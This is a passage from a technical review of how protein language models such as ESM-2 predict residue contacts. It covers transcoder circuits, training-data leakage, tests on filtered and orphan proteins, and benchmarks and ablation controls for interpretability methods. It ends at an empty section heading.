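An SAE describes the residual stream at one layer but not how the network computes the next layer's. Tsui and colleagues modeled that step with transcoders when they searched for family classification circuits in the 8-million-parameter ESM-2. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward network and predicts its output using a small number of active latents. It can therefore replace the feed-forward network, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation.

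Their method, ProtoMech, uses cross-layer transcoders, in which the latents of each layer contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the latents and the predicted output are

aˡ = TopK( Eˡ(xˡ − bˡ) + cˡ )

ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏˡ aᵏ + bˡ, summed over the layers k from 1 to ℓ,

where xˡ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward network, Eˡ and Dᵏˡ are learned matrices, and bˡ and cˡ are learned vectors. Because a layer-1 latent can contribute directly to the output of layer 5, the intermediate layers don't each need a latent to pass the same information along.

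Tsui and colleagues trained the transcoders on 5 million proteins and tested how well the replacement model preserved two abilities. The table gives the average F1 score for deciding whether a protein belongs to a family, and the average rank correlation for predicting the effects of mutations.

| Model | Family classification | Effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM-2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
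| Cross-layer transcoders, all latents | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, all latents | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Circuits from cross-layer transcoders | 0.73 | 0.38 |

With all latents, the cross-layer version recovers 89 per cent of the original performance on families and 82 per cent on mutations. The circuits use less than 1 per cent of the latents. The connections between layers improve performance a lot on families but only slightly on mutations.

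Some of the circuits resemble the one in MetXA. In the circuit for protein kinases, a layer-1 latent for the amino acid arginine feeds a layer-3 latent for a three-residue motif in the enzyme's active site. Latents in layer 5 then respond to larger binding regions. Because the method and model size are both different, this is some independent support for a progression from single amino acids to longer patterns. But Tsui and colleagues chose their examples partly because biological annotations existed for them.

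Tsui and colleagues didn't test contact prediction, and their replacement model couldn't have explained it because it keeps the attention heads' original outputs. If the attention maps also come from the original model, the contact regression predicts the same contacts no matter which latents a researcher removes. To study contacts, the replacement model would have to compute its own attention. When they tried this, errors accumulated from layer to layer and performance dropped substantially.

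The closest they come to a contact is a layer-3 latent active on a small binding domain of protein G. It responds to the attraction between hydrophobic residues, most notably leucine at position 5 and tryptophan at position 43, and its activation weakens when glutamine replaces the tryptophan. Testing whether the latent affects the attention between those two residues would connect this method to contact prediction.

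Model size is another obstacle. The 8-million-parameter model predicts contacts poorly, but cross-layer transcoders grow quickly as layers are added. The smaller model's six layers require 6 × 7/2 = 21 D matrices, while the 33 layers of the 650-million-parameter model require 561. With 4,096 latents per layer, the larger model's transcoders would have about 3.1 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the model itself.

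### Work since the circuit study

Nainani and colleagues presented their study at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. In September 2026, their laboratory's page still listed only the August 2025 preprint, with no extension to more proteins.

Other researchers have mostly applied circuit methods to different behaviours. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer et al., 2026) extended the transcoders to ProGen3, which generates new proteins, and studied generation and the effects of mutations. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (Lu, Brinkmann et al., 2026) analysed ESMFold's folding module rather than the language model that supplies its input.

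A larger ESM-2 may be a better model in which to trace the next contact circuit. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on the 3-billion-parameter version do much better at contact map prediction than those trained on smaller models. That is also the version in which Zhang and colleagues first observed the jumps, so a researcher could choose from many more proteins than the two Nainani and colleagues used.

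## Tests on unseen proteins and other architectures

Nearly everything known about how ESM-2 predicts contacts comes from proteins with many relatives. Each of the 1,431 proteins that Zhang and colleagues used has more than 1,000 sequences in its alignment. The two proteins in the circuit study and Thorstenson's 200 come from the same set. ESM-2 may score well on such proteins because it has learned general rules linking sequence to structure, or because it has stored the correlations of each large family. To find out which, researchers need to test it on proteins whose relatives are missing from the training data.

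### Relatives in the training data

Lin and colleagues found that ESM-2's contact precision was generally higher for proteins with more relatives among its training sequences. Precision also tended to be higher for proteins on which the model had lower perplexity. With each increase in model size, precision rose far more for some proteins than for the rest, mostly those whose residues the larger model predicted much better than the smaller one did.

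T1056, a target from the 2020 round of CASP, is an example. Lin and colleagues trained a small module to predict coordinates from the internal vectors of each ESM-2 model. The error for T1056 was 4.0 ångströms with the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.6 with the 15-billion-parameter model, the largest. Perplexity on this protein fell from 6.7 to 2.1 between the same two models. The largest model's average perplexity on held-out sequences is 6.37, so it has probably stored a good deal about this protein's family.

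Leakage is overlap between the proteins used for evaluation and those in the pretraining data. ESM-2's training data contained no structures, so the model could not have memorised contacts from it. Leakage does let ESM-2 learn the correlations in a family's sequences, which are also what a Potts model learns from. A high score on a large family is therefore a fair measure of how much ESM-2 has learned about that family. It is misleading only when used to predict performance on families absent from the pretraining data.

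### Filtering out close relatives

Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, measured how leakage affects predictions of the temperature at which proteins melt. Researchers usually make sure test proteins differ from the labelled proteins used to train the predictor, but ignore the much larger set of sequences used to pretrain the language model. Hermann and colleagues compared this practice with a split that also keeps the test proteins dissimilar from the pretraining data. The usual practice distorted measured performance by 11.1 per cent on average.

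Thorstenson applied the same kind of filter to contact prediction:

1. Collect 553 proteins from CAMEO, a continuous blind test of structure prediction, whose structures were deposited in or after September 2022. ESM-2's training sequences date from 2021.
2. Search for each protein in UniRef50, the database behind ESM-2's training set, which groups similar sequences into clusters and keeps one representative of each. Discard the protein if a match covers at least 80 per cent of its length with at least 50 per cent identical residues. This leaves 56 proteins.
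3. Discard proteins shorter than 75 residues, which have few long-range pairs. This leaves 39.
4. Use ten of these to choose attention heads and the other 29 for evaluation.

A match has to cover at least 160 residues of a 200-residue protein, and at least half of the aligned residues have to be identical. The filter removed 90 per cent of the proteins, so a recent deposition date is weak evidence that a protein is new to the model. Laboratories often solve structures of proteins whose sequences, or close relatives, have been in the databases for years.

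Thorstenson searched the 2025 release of UniRef50 because the 2021 release was no longer easy to search. The newer release holds more sequences, so filtering against it should remove more proteins. Repeating the filter with a 2024 release changed the set of remaining proteins by at most two and barely affected the comparison between methods.

Thorstenson doesn't discuss a side effect of using a recent database release. A natural protein whose sequence entered the database after 2021 now matches its own cluster, so the filter discards it even if ESM-2's training data contained nothing like it. The 56 proteins that passed the filter are therefore probably missing from the database altogether, and they could well be designed proteins. Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, so the test may partly measure something other than accuracy on new natural families. The released log of the filter's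 decisions should make this easy to check.

### Precision on the filtered proteins

The table compares long-range P@L/2 on the 200 proteins from large families and the 29 filtered ones. The categorical Jacobian scores pairs by substituting amino acids, and the other two methods use attention maps.

| ESM-2 model | Method | 200 proteins | 29 filtered proteins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million | Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 | −0.364 |
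| 650 million | Average of ten heads | 0.762 | 0.459 | −0.303 |
| 650 million | Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 | −0.282 |
| 3 billion | Categorical Jacobian | 0.742 | 0.369 | −0.373 |
| 3 billion | Average of ten heads | 0.790 | 0.463 | −0.327 |
| 3 billion | Best single head | 0.722 | 0.347 | −0.375 |

Precision falls by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points with every method. It remains far above the few per cent expected from random pairs, so ESM-2 predicts many contacts in proteins without close relatives in its training data.

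The larger model's advantage almost disappears on the 29 proteins. With averaged heads, it leads by 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 on the 200. Thorstenson concludes that part of its usual lead comes from memorisation. That would fit with Lin and colleagues' finding that extra parameters help most with small families, since a larger model can store more of these families, which wouldn't help it with proteins that have no family to store.

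However, 29 proteins are too few to establish this. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 0.10 across proteins, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.10/√29, or about 0.019. A measured lead of 0.004 would then be compatible with a true lead of 0.028.

Thorstenson also argues that memorisation explains part of the Jacobian's advantage over the best single head. In the 650-million-parameter model, the Jacobian leads by 5.5 points on the 200 proteins and trails by 2.7 on the filtered ones, although this deficit isn't statistically significant. But in the 3-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian leads by about 2 points on both sets.

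Heads chosen with familiar proteins work nearly as well on unfamiliar ones. In an earlier version of the test, Thorstenson chose the heads with proteins from the large families. Their average beat the Jacobian by 7.2 points on recent proteins, compared with 9.0 for heads chosen with filtered proteins. Thorstenson attributes the wider gap to the removal of contamination that had inflated the Jacobian's score. But the Jacobian doesn't use selected heads, so choosing them differently can't change its score. The new heads may suit these proteins slightly better, or the evaluated proteins may have differed. In either case, the small difference suggests that ESM-2 represents the contacts of familiar and unfamiliar proteins in much the same heads.

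### How much of the fall is leakage

Thorstenson treats the fall as an upper bound on the effect of leakage, because the filtered proteins are also harder. Results on 16 free-modelling targets from CASP14, the 2020 round of CASP, show how much difficulty can matter. These targets have no similar known structure to use as a template, and the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored only 0.166 on them with averaged heads and 0.103 with the Jacobian. Nobody filtered them against ESM-2's training data, which is newer than the targets and may contain their exact sequences, so having seen a sequence evidently doesn't guarantee a good contact map. But many free-modelling targets have few relatives, so the low scores could reflect the model's unfamiliarity with these proteins as well as their difficulty.

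Part of the fall may also come from a change in the definition of a contact. Thorstenson used a cutoff of 8 ångströms for both sets, but measured distances between Cβ atoms for the 200 proteins and between Cα atoms for the filtered ones. The side chains of touching residues often point towards each other, which brings their Cβ atoms closer together than their Cα atoms. The Cα definition therefore tends to count fewer contacts, so some predictions that would be correct under the Cβ definition are scored as errors. Rescoring the 200 proteins with Cα atoms would show how large this effect is.

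The filter, however, leaves many distant relatives in place. Two proteins with 35 per cent identical residues usually have the same fold, and such a pair would pass. So would a protein that shares one whole domain with a well-known family, if that domain makes up less than 80 per cent of its length. Thorstenson acknowledges that the filter doesn't control for shared folds. The 30 to 37 points lost by averaged heads and the Jacobian are therefore a rough upper bound on the effect of close relatives, but not on the full benefit ESM-2 gets from familiar families, because a stricter filter could lower the scores further.

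A cleaner experiment would keep the test proteins the same and change the training data. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (2026) did this for domain annotation, the task of finding known domains in a sequence. The researchers divided sequences into training, validation and test sets with no detectable relationship between them, and trained models that differed only in how much of the pretraining data overlapped with the test set. Overlap substantially increased the share of test domains that the models found but hardly changed performance on the validation set, so the models had learned about the test families rather than improved in general. The same design would work for contacts, and differences in protein difficulty could not confound the result because every model would be tested on the same proteins.

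### Other models with attention in both directions

Thorstenson tested several other models, because explaining contact maps in attention would reveal little about protein language models in general if only ESM-2 had them. AMPLIFY is a masked language model whose training data include a large collection of antibodies. In ProtT5, an encoder processes a sequence with residues missing, and a decoder outputs the missing ones. Thorstenson used the encoder's attention maps, in which every position can attend to every other. ProGen2 learns to predict the next residue from those before it.

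| Model | Parameters | Best head, 200 proteins | Ten heads, 200 proteins | Ten heads, 29 filtered proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b | 650 million | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.348 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 0.678 | 0.762 | 0.459 |
| AMPLIFY | 350 million | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.262 |
| ProtT5-XL | 3 billion | 0.644 | 0.727 | 0.418 |
| ESMC | 300 million | 0.721 | 0.764 | not reported |
| ProGen2-xlarge | 6.4 billion | 0.193 | 0.112 | not reported |

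All the models with attention in both directions have heads that predict contacts well. In ESM-1b, ESM-2, AMPLIFY and ProtT5, the best head is in one of the last four layers. The models differ in how widely the signal is spread across heads. The same head is best for 70 per cent of proteins in AMPLIFY, but for only 27 per cent in ProtT5. AMPLIFY therefore does best with three heads averaged, and averaging twenty lowers its precision by about 7 points.

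In AMPLIFY, the contact signal appears late. Thorstenson substituted amino acids and measured how the vectors in different layers responded. Precision was 0.080 in layer 24, 0.170 in layer 28 and 0.490 in layer 31, the last layer. A circuit study of how this model combines information from two touching residues would need to concentrate on its final few layers.

ESMC's higher scores are hard to interpret. With the Jacobian, its 300-million- and 600-million-parameter versions score 0.760 and 0.787 on the 200 proteins, both higher than the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. But ESMC dates from 2024 and was trained on far more sequences, so its training data may include relatives of proteins that were new to ESM-2. The same caution applies to AMPLIFY's score on the filtered proteins. A fair test of either model would need proteins that appeared after 2024.

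An independent study supports the results for ProtT5. In *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models*, Papazoglou, Chatzigoulas and colleagues (2025) fitted a contact regression to 20 proteins for each of three models and tested it on 14,988 others. The average F1 score was 0.81 for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and 0.79 and 0.76 for two versions of ProtT5. These scores probably overstate how well the regressions predict contacts. For RNA, the study averages the F1 scores for contacts and non-contacts. If it did the same for proteins, a classifier that predicted no contacts would score about 0.5.

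Papazoglou and colleagues then tried the same approach on language models of RNA, which also folds into three-dimensional shapes, but it largely failed. Even with 362 training structures, the best classifier's predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with the true contacts, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect predictions give 1. Attention in both directions is evidently not enough to produce a contact map. Papazoglou and colleagues mainly blame the models' architecture, but one of the models, RiNALMo, has 650 million parameters and 33 layers of 20 heads, the same as the ESM-2 model used in most interpretability studies. The training sequences, or the way RNA evolves, seem at least as likely to be responsible.

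### Why left-to-right models might lose the signal

In ProGen2-xlarge, the best head scores 0.193, compared with 0.678 in ESM-2. The best head in ProGen2-large, which has 2.7 billion parameters, scores 0.033 on a smaller set of 50 proteins, which is close to chance. Substituting amino acids and measuring the response in the last layer's vectors doesn't recover the signal either, with a precision of 0.056 for the larger model and 0.013 for the smaller one.

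Both are causal models, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If residues 21 and 55 touch, the model can use 21 to predict 55 but not the reverse. This alone shouldn't destroy the contact map, because a contact needs to appear in only one direction to be found.

The order of prediction can also lead a causal model to attend between positions that aren't coupled. In the earlier example of three positions, A and C are each coupled to B but not to each other, so A doesn't help a model predict C if the model also receives B. But if the positions occur along the chain in the order A, C, B, a causal model has to predict C before it receives B. Its best clue is then A, which matches C 79 per cent of the time, so it should learn to attend from C to A. Real proteins have long networks of contacts, and a causal model predicts every residue without the ones that come after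 it, so its attention may well contain many more of these indirect correlations than ESM-2's does.

The readout may also be partly responsible for the collapse. A causal model predicts residue 55 from its vector at position 54, so the head that looks up residue 21 should attend from 54 to 21. The attention map would then show the contact one position off. Thorstenson doesn't describe any correction for this. Between neighbouring strands, a pair that is off by one is often still a contact, so the shift probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. Moving the maps by one position before scoring them would quickly show how much it does explain.

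The comparison can't establish that left-to-right training is the cause. Thorstenson notes that the tested models also differ in family, training data, size, year and position encoding, and presents the result as an association. Size is an unlikely explanation, since the larger ProGen2 does better than the smaller one but much worse than far smaller masked models. However, the two ProGen2 models share a design and training data, so they are little more than one example. The decisive experiment would be to train the same network twice on the same sequences, once to fill in masked residues and once to predict the next residue.

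Left-to-right pretraining apparently doesn't prevent such heads from forming later. Qwen, the text model in the RumiFold study, also processes its input from left to right, but it developed them after training on protein structures, which rewards contacts directly. Few studies have examined contacts in other left-to-right protein models.

### Orphan proteins

Orphan proteins have no detectable relatives outside a small group of species, so they can be used to test how well a model works when it can't rely on a memorised protein family. Earlier reports were encouraging. *SPOT-Contact-LM* (2022) describes a network trained on known structures that uses ESM-1b's outputs to predict contacts. On proteins without relatives, its F1 score was 48.7 per cent higher than that of trRosetta, a method based on alignments. trRosetta has almost no alignment data to use for such proteins, so the higher score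 doesn't imply that the network's predictions were accurate. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* (2024) also calls the results of ESMFold and OmegaFold on orphan proteins promising.

Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in a larger study, *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*. They examined 8,974 groups of orphan proteins from root-knot nematodes, worms that damage crops, and predicted structures with AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold. Each program estimates its own accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. For orphans, the typical estimate was below 70, which counts as low, and ESMFold gave the lowest estimates.

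No orphan in the study has an experimentally determined structure, so Seçkin and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy and instead checked whether the programs agreed with one another. Where confidence was low, the predicted structures differed substantially, so at most one of them could be right.

The low confidence may also arise because many orphans have no stable fold. Seçkin and colleagues tested this with three programs that predict disorder. The one that relies on a protein language model predicted more disorder in orphans than in other proteins, but the other two showed no significant difference. Lack of a stable fold therefore probably doesn't account for all of the low confidence.

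The programs agreed much more on secondary structure, sharing about 70 per cent of helices and strands even when they disagreed about the overall fold. This suggests that protein models have learned some general rules for local structure but depend much more on familiar families for long-range contacts. The conclusion is less certain because ESMFold's folding module could fail on an orphan even if ESM-2's attention maps contained the right contacts. Checking the contact maps directly would require experimental structures of orphans.

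### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins can switch between two stable folds, and some families contain members that fold differently from the rest. If ESM-2 recalls contacts for a whole family, it should tend to predict the family's usual contact map for every member. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report that ESM-2 predicts multiple stable conformations inaccurately.

An inaccurate map can result from two different failures, however. ESM-2 might predict only the more common fold, or it might mix the contacts of both, which would produce apparent false positives when scored against either structure alone. Scoring each map against both structures would distinguish these failures. Pairs of proteins with nearly identical sequences but different folds would be a harder test, since a model that only identifies the family should predict the same contacts for both.

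## Contact prediction as a benchmark for interpretability methods

A known protein structure can show whether ESM-2's contact map is right, but not whether an explanation of how ESM-2 produced the map is right, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. The two questions are easy to confuse because both are answered with numbers calculated from contacts. A long-range P@L/2 of 0.87 measures how accurately the model predicts contacts. A circuit that preserves 70 per cent of contact recovery has passed a test of sufficiency, meaning that its components restore most of the signal when all others keep their values from the failing run. A different set of components might pass the same test, and the circuit might fail a different test.

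Researchers who study text models have dealt with the lack of ground truth in two ways. Some train models to contain a mechanism they chose in advance. Others agree on shared tasks and scores for ordinary models.

### Models with a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, released 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most of them implement a short program, and the training works like this:

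1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head.
2. Run the network on one input, but give an assigned component the activation it has on another input. Make the same swap in the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ.
3. Swap the activation of a component that has no assigned step, and penalise the network if its output changes.

Without step 3, the assigned components can behave correctly while others also contribute to the answer, so the model's real circuit would differ from the intended one. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until each passed both kinds of swap on every validation example.

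A researcher can then run a circuit-finding method on these models and compare the result with the true circuit. Gupta and colleagues scored five methods by how often each ranked a connection inside the true circuit above one outside it. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, a slower method that tests each connection by intervening on it. This is mildly reassuring for the contact circuits, because Nainani and colleagues used both integrated gradients and plain attribution patching.

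The ranking may not hold for ESM-2. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because of the training, and small gradients would put gradient methods at a disadvantage. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Even the ground truth depends partly on the type of intervention. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but setting them to zero did for some components.

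### Shared tasks for ordinary models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks, including the Mary and John task. It covers four ordinary language models and a small one with a known circuit. Each input is paired with a fixed altered version, so every method has to explain the same difference. Researchers develop their methods on public examples and submit the results for scoring on a private set. For the Mary and John task, the private set contains names and objects that aren't in the public training and test sets.

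The benchmark scores a circuit C by its faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component set to its value from the twin. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and calculate two areas. One is the area under the curve of f, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model.

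Suppose f is 1.2 over half the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half. The area under the curve is 1.0, the same as for a circuit that always matches the model, but the area between the curve and 1 is 0.2. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, in which case it performs well but explains the model badly.

Averaging over circuit sizes avoids an arbitrary threshold, but contact circuits contain only about 1 per cent of the active latent–token pairs. On a linear scale, sizes up to 1 per cent account for a hundredth of the area under the curve, so a method could fail at every size of interest with almost no effect on its score. Contact circuits would need a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

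Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask did best at finding circuits. In a competition built on this benchmark, combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Both techniques would be easy to try on contact circuits.

### How the recovery formula changes the score

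The choice of m is less settled for contacts than for text. The table extends the earlier example of two residue pairs with full-sequence probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It compares Zhang and colleagues' pair-by-pair formula with Nainani and colleagues' ratio of totals. The last column shows a possible alternative, 1 − Σ(a − b)²/Σa², where a is the full-sequence probability and b the masked one.

| Masked probabilities | What changed | Zhang and colleagues | Nainani and colleagues | Squared error |
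|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | The contact moved to the wrong pair | 0.22 | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | The contact no longer stands out | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | A false contact appeared | 1.10 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | Both probabilities halved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The ratio of totals gives a perfect score to two maps that have lost the contact. Zhang and colleagues' formula detects the swap, but it gives the false contact a score above 1. It also gives 0.61 to the map that doesn't distinguish the two pairs, which is above their cutoff of 0.5 for a recovered contact. The squared error penalises false contacts but gives only a small penalty when all contacts weaken together. A benchmark could publish the contact probability of every pair, so that anyone can rescore a circuit with a different formula.

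All three formulas use the model's own full-sequence map as the reference. This is the right choice for judging an explanation, because an explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Thresholds, test proteins and readouts

Nainani and colleagues' threshold of 70 per cent of clean recovery is much stricter in some layers than in others, because the error term of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserves some recovery by itself. In layer 8 of TOP2, the error term alone gives 0.59, against a threshold of 0.60 and a clean recovery of 0.86. By Mueller and colleagues' formula, a circuit that just reached the threshold there would have a faithfulness of

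(0.60 − 0.59) / (0.86 − 0.59) = 0.04.

In layer 4 of MetXA, where the error term contributes almost nothing, the same threshold corresponds to a faithfulness of 0.69.

Test cases are available from many more than two proteins. In the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest context that produces a jump for each of 3,491 segment pairs. Of these pairs, 2,625 have centres 15 residues apart, 763 are 50 to 100 apart, and 103 are further apart. Some pairs come from the same protein, so a benchmark should put all of a protein's pairs in either the public or the private set. It should also include contacts that return gradually, because a method tested only on jumps might work only for abrupt changes.

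The readout limits which components a method can find. The contact regression takes attention maps from every layer, but an intervention can change only the maps of later layers. Patching a latent in layer 32 of the 650-million-parameter model affects only the maps of layer 33, so late components will tend to look unimportant. The categorical Jacobian doesn't have this problem, because it measures the amino acid predictions at the end of the network. It takes many model runs for a whole protein, but scoring the contacts between two segments would require substitutions in only one of them. For a segment of 11 residues, that is 11 × 19 + 1 = 210 runs.

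### Grading sparse autoencoders by contacts

Contact accuracy can also measure how much information an SAE loses. A researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leaves out the error term, runs the remaining layers and scores the new contact map.In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs for the largest model tested did best at contact prediction. But larger models also predict contacts better without an SAE, so the raw score partly measures the model. If SAEs for the 8-million- and 650-million-parameter ESM-2 each preserved 90 per cent of their model's long-range precision at L, they would score 0.14 and 0.45. A fairer grade is the share of contact accuracy that survives:

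share = (P reconstructed − P baseline) / (P original − P baseline),

where P baseline is the precision after replacing the layer's activations with an average. The baseline is needed because the regression still receives unaltered attention maps from earlier layers, which may contain some contacts.

A high share shows that the latents carry the information, but not that anyone can interpret them. Rotating the 1,280 numbers of the residual stream into new axes loses no information, so the rotated axes would score perfectly without explaining anything. Mueller and colleagues tested interpretability more directly by checking whether changing a feature alters the model's behaviour in the way expected from the feature's supposed meaning. SAE features did no better than single neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find the directions that represent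 a chosen concept. These results come from text models. An equivalent test for proteins would need a concept that researchers can vary independently of the rest of the sequence, such as the position of a residue's contact partner.

### Controls for removing attention heads

Some attention heads in ESM-2 have maps that closely match contacts, and removing these heads would test whether the model uses them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes several ways such a test can mislead.

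The first is removing something other than the intended head. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. Setting a head's slice to zero before the multiplication removes that head, but setting it to zero afterwards removes an arbitrary mixture of all the heads. Huang found the faulty version in existing code and compared it with the correct one in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires repeating a word. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The mistake would be just as easy to make in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Each layer has 20 heads that output 64 numbers each, for a total of 1,280. The residual stream is the same size, so the program runs normally even when the wrong slice is set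 to zero.

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered 99.5 per cent of the repetition examples correctly and none of the examples in a separate arithmetic task. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100 per cent it doesn't reflect a loss of confidence that leaves the top answer unchanged. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. Contact precision has a similar weakness, since it changes only when pairs enter or leave the top of the ranking. The log-probability of a masked residue that has a distant contact would be a more sensitive measure of a head's effect on ESM-2's own predictions.

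Huang chose five heads using half of the repetition examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five.

The chosen heads might still be useful for many tasks, so Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on repetition. The difference was 0.139, which random heads matched or exceeded about 8 per cent of the time. In a larger run, the difference fell to 0.056, and random heads matched it 27 per cent of the time. The heads clearly matter for repetition, but the evidence that they are specific to it is weak. Huang also notes that zeroing a head creates activations that did not occur in training, so replacing the head's output with an average would be a useful check.

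These controls would be easy to apply to contacts. Eight of the ten heads Thorstenson identified are in layers 28 to 32, which leaves 92 other heads in those layers for comparison. For the unrelated task, researchers could use proteins with a repeated segment, where the model can fill in a masked residue by copying. If removing the contact heads harms copying as much as it harms the prediction of residues with distant contacts, the heads probably do something more general.

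### Right answers from a default

A method may also find a real circuit but lead researchers to misinterpret what it does. For example, the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 predicts methionine at the first position by default. Someone who tested the model only on proteins that begin with methionine might wrongly conclude that it recognises the start of a real protein.

Jedryszek and Crook tested how far the default prediction of methionine depends on the sequence by masking the first position of 63 sequences, including real, shuffled and random ones. Methionine was the top prediction for 57. The other six sequences each repeated a single amino acid. When the masked position was followed by a lengthening chain of alanines, methionine's logit stayed about the same, while alanine's rose and overtook it after nine or ten residues. The default is therefore always present at the first position, and the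 prediction changes only when evidence from the sequence outweighs it.

The study also shows how little a sufficiency test can establish. Jedryszek and Crook isolated a small circuit that passed the test perfectly, predicting methionine at the first position every time. But it also predicted methionine at 41 per cent of the internal positions they tested, where the full model never did. The rest of the network normally outweighs this default prediction at internal positions, and a test restricted to the first position couldn't reveal that.

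The circuit also depended on where components were removed. When they were removed only at the masked position, two attention heads were enough, one in the first layer and one in the last. When they were removed at every position, the circuit also needed feed-forward networks in earlier layers. Both results are correct for their own test, so a benchmark has to specify where its interventions apply.

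Such simple defaults can't explain most of ESM-2's long-range contacts, because these differ from protein to protein. In MetXA, recovery is only 0.02 when two more residues are masked, so the positions of the two segments alone don't produce the contact. A family-wide default is harder to rule out, because on ordinary members it predicts the same map as an explanation based on the protein's own residues. A benchmark therefore needs family members with a different fold, for which the two explanations predict different maps.

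### What a contact map leaves out

Even a complete explanation of contacts would cover only part of what protein models represent. A contact map records whether two residues are close, but not the distance between them. It also doesn't distinguish a structure from its mirror image or directly describe how the backbone bends and twists.

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, looked for such local shapes in the 8-million-parameter ESM-2. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents per layer, then tried to predict where each latent is active, using 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 residues, mostly of the backbone's geometry. In layer 4, the predictions were significantly better than chance for 93 per cent of latents, but most were weak. On a scale where guessing gives about 0.01 and perfect predictions give 1, 82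 per cent of these latents scored below 0.3 and 6 per cent above 0.6.

Local geometry can still separate latents that share a database label. Four latents in layer 4 matched the same ATPase domain, but each was active on a different part of it. TOP2's domain detectors are labeled with the same kind of domain. They come from a larger model and other SAEs, but they too might represent separate pieces of the domain rather than the whole domain.

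Setlur and colleagues also removed 200 latents and measured how the predicted contact maps changed across 947 proteins. A significant share shifted the relevant feature of the map more than control latents did. For one latent they examined closely, they report in the text that removing it made contacts at intermediate separations less likely, but in the caption that contacts 25 to 48 positions apart became more likely. The experiment is preliminary, and this model predicts contacts poorly to begin with.

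ESMFold's folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks that processes ESM-2's output, keeps one vector for each residue and another for each pair of residues. Liu, Fan and colleagues trained SAEs on the trunk and measured what the SAE latents add to the final vectors of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 (*Structure, Not Sequence*, 2026). The table gives the AUROC of simple classifiers.

| Property | ESM-2 vectors | With trunk latents | Gain |
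|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 | 0.318 |
| Whether a pairing between strands continues | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.209 |
| Whether paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| Whether a residue binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.014 |
| Whether a residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The trunk adds a lot of information about relations between residues and almost none about single residues. The gain is largest for contacts, but this doesn't mean that ESM-2 lacks contact information, because Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the vectors of the two residues and not the attention maps, where contacts are much easier to read. Adding the attention maps to the baseline would show how much the trunk adds beyond ESM-2.

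A contact map shows whether paired strands run in the same or opposite directions, but a summary score can lose this information. Suppose two 11-residue strands run in opposite directions, and a masked input makes the model predict that they run in the same direction. Ten of the 11 contacts move from one diagonal of the 11 by 11 block to the other, and the central one stays in place. If every predicted contact has a probability of 1 and every other pair 0, Nainani and colleagues' formula still gives 1, while Zhang and colleagues' gives 1/11, or 0.09.

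### What a stronger benchmark would contain

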